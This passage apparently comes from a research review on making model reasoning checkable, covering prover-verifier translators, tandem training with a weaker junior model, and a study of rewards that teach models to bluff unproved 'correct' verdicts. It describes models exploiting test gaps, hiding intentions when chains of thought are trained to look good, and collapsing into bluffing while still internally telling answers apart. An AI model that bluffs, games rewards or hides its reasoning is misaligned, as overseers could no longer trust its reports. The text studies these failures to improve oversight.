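In the experiment, the solver and translators were 7-billion-parameter Llama models, and the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters. On 1,024 school arithmetic problems, the solver scored 57.0% and its translated solutions scored 56.9%. A prover trained in the ordinary game scored 22.3%.

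The loss of accuracy disappeared, but the design almost guarantees this, because the translator loses reward whenever it changes the answer. It matters more whether the translations are as legible as solutions from the ordinary game. Kim and Lee report that the translations became shorter and better structured, but did not test them with people. They also suggest that the ordinary prover may have scored low because it had to write its proof without reasoning first. Letting it reason first might recover some of the accuracy without a translator.

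### Does a translation show how the model found the answer?

Kim and Lee's game does not ensure this, because "faithful" refers only to the final answer. If the solver remembered that the primes below 20 add up to 77, the translator could still write out a clean sum. A reader could confirm the answer but would not learn how the solver got it. That is enough for someone who only needs a correct answer, but not for a developer who wants to know whether a model solved a programming task or exploited a gap in the tests. The developer could compare the translation with the solver's own text, perhaps using a model like DeepSeek's meta-verifier, but the game includes no such check.

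A separate translator still has an advantage for oversight. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a chain of thought to look good may teach a model to hide its intentions. With a translator, developers can avoid training the solver's chain of thought this way and keep it as evidence, even if it is hard to read.

People seem to prefer rewritten reasoning. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants rated how easily they could follow each step. DeepSeek-R1's raw chains of thought scored 3.46, compared with 4.28 for explanations written afterwards and 4.54 for summaries. These ratings measure how clear the text seemed, not whether readers could find mistakes in it.

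### Writing solutions together with a weaker model

Tandem training makes a weaker model help write each solution, instead of having a verifier judge legibility. In *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), the model being trained, called the senior, writes each solution with a weaker, frozen model called the junior. A coin flip decides which of them writes next, and the senior earns a reward only if the joint solution is correct. In one test, the senior had learned a special notation for arithmetic that the junior did not use. Within 20 updates, the share of the senior's solutions with this notation fell from 99% to zero, and its accuracy stayed above the junior's.

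*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, June 2026) applied the method to competition mathematics. The senior was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the junior was a frozen copy of the same model from before training. Control could pass between them at every word. If it had passed only at the end of a sentence, the senior could have kept control by never finishing one. GRPO then updated the senior using only the tokens the senior had written.

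In the test, the two models took turns writing one reasoning step each. The table gives averages over four benchmarks. The last column measures how unpredictable the senior's text was to the junior, so lower is better.

| Training of the senior | Pass@4 alone | Pass@4 with the junior | Share kept | Junior's cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, best version | 55.6 | 52.4 | 94.3% | 0.129 |
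| GRPO, 120 steps | 53.1 | 50.6 | 95.2% | 0.114 |
| GRPO with a strong KL penalty | 50.2 | 49.2 | 98.0% | 0.114 |
| Tandem, 120 steps | 54.9 | 54.7 | 99.8% | 0.118 |

Tandem training almost eliminated the loss from sharing the work, with little or no loss of accuracy when the senior worked alone. A KL penalty towards the same junior could not do both. But ordinary GRPO already kept 94.3% when the work was shared, so there was little loss to remove. The gain in predictability was also small. Cross-entropy fell from 0.129 to 0.118, which means that the typical probability the junior gave the senior's tokens rose from 0.88 to 0.89. After the same number of steps, ordinary GRPO was slightly more predictable than tandem training, though less accurate.

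Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that a correct joint solution doesn't prove that the junior understood the senior. The junior may have reasoned partly on its own, or the senior may have corrected its mistakes. The junior is also an earlier version of the senior, which makes it a poor substitute for a human reader. They propose training with juniors that match particular levels of human skill, but say that suitable models don't yet exist.

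### When a reward pays for unproved claims

All these methods assume that the model offers something to check. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, November 2026) examines when training teaches a model to avoid offering it. Suppose a model has to say whether a program is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a computer can confirm. If it answers "correct", tests can't prove the claim. The reward is $b$ for every "correct" and $r$ for a confirmed failure, so answering "correct" on a buggy program is a bluff that always receives $b$.

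Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt to show a failure succeeds. In a GRPO group of $n$ answers to a buggy program, $k$ of them bluffs, the average advantages are

$$
\bar{A}_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}(b - pr), \qquad \bar{A}_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}(pr - b)
$$

Training should therefore favour honest attempts over bluffing when $pr/b > 1$. With $p = 0.7$ and $b = 1$, it should favour bluffing at a reward of $r = 1.2$ and honesty at $r = 2$. This version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation; doing so would shift the threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on logic puzzles, programs, and arithmetic problems where the safe answer was "I don't know". No run above the threshold collapsed, which they defined as ending with honesty at or below 20%.

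Some runs just below the threshold also recovered, because training made attempts succeed more often. On one set of puzzles, $p$ rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised $pr/b$ from 0.95 to above 1. To confirm the cause, the researchers replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, at the original success rate. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the runs with the checker stayed honest or became honest again, while all nine with the lottery collapsed.

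A higher reward for honest answers doesn't always help. Training on correct programs makes the model more likely to answer "correct", even for buggy programs, so runs slightly above the threshold at first bluffed more. When the reward is very high, models instead recognise fewer correct programs. At $pr/b = 3$, the share that two code models recognised fell from 80% and 74% before training to 45% and 52% after 100 steps. On harder puzzles, training first with a reward only for proven answers and then switching to a ratio that was too low for the original model worked better. Honesty stayed at 67% or more in all three runs, whereas in models trained at that ratio from the start it fell to between 4% and 15% and only partly recovered.

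These were small models, and the researchers deliberately chose a reward function that rewards bluffs. They also checked whether the models had lost the ability to tell the answers apart. Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a simple classifier to a model's internal activations on the logic puzzles. Ten of the models trained from that one collapsed, giving the same verdict on nearly every puzzle, but in all ten the classifier's scores still separated the two kinds of puzzle well.
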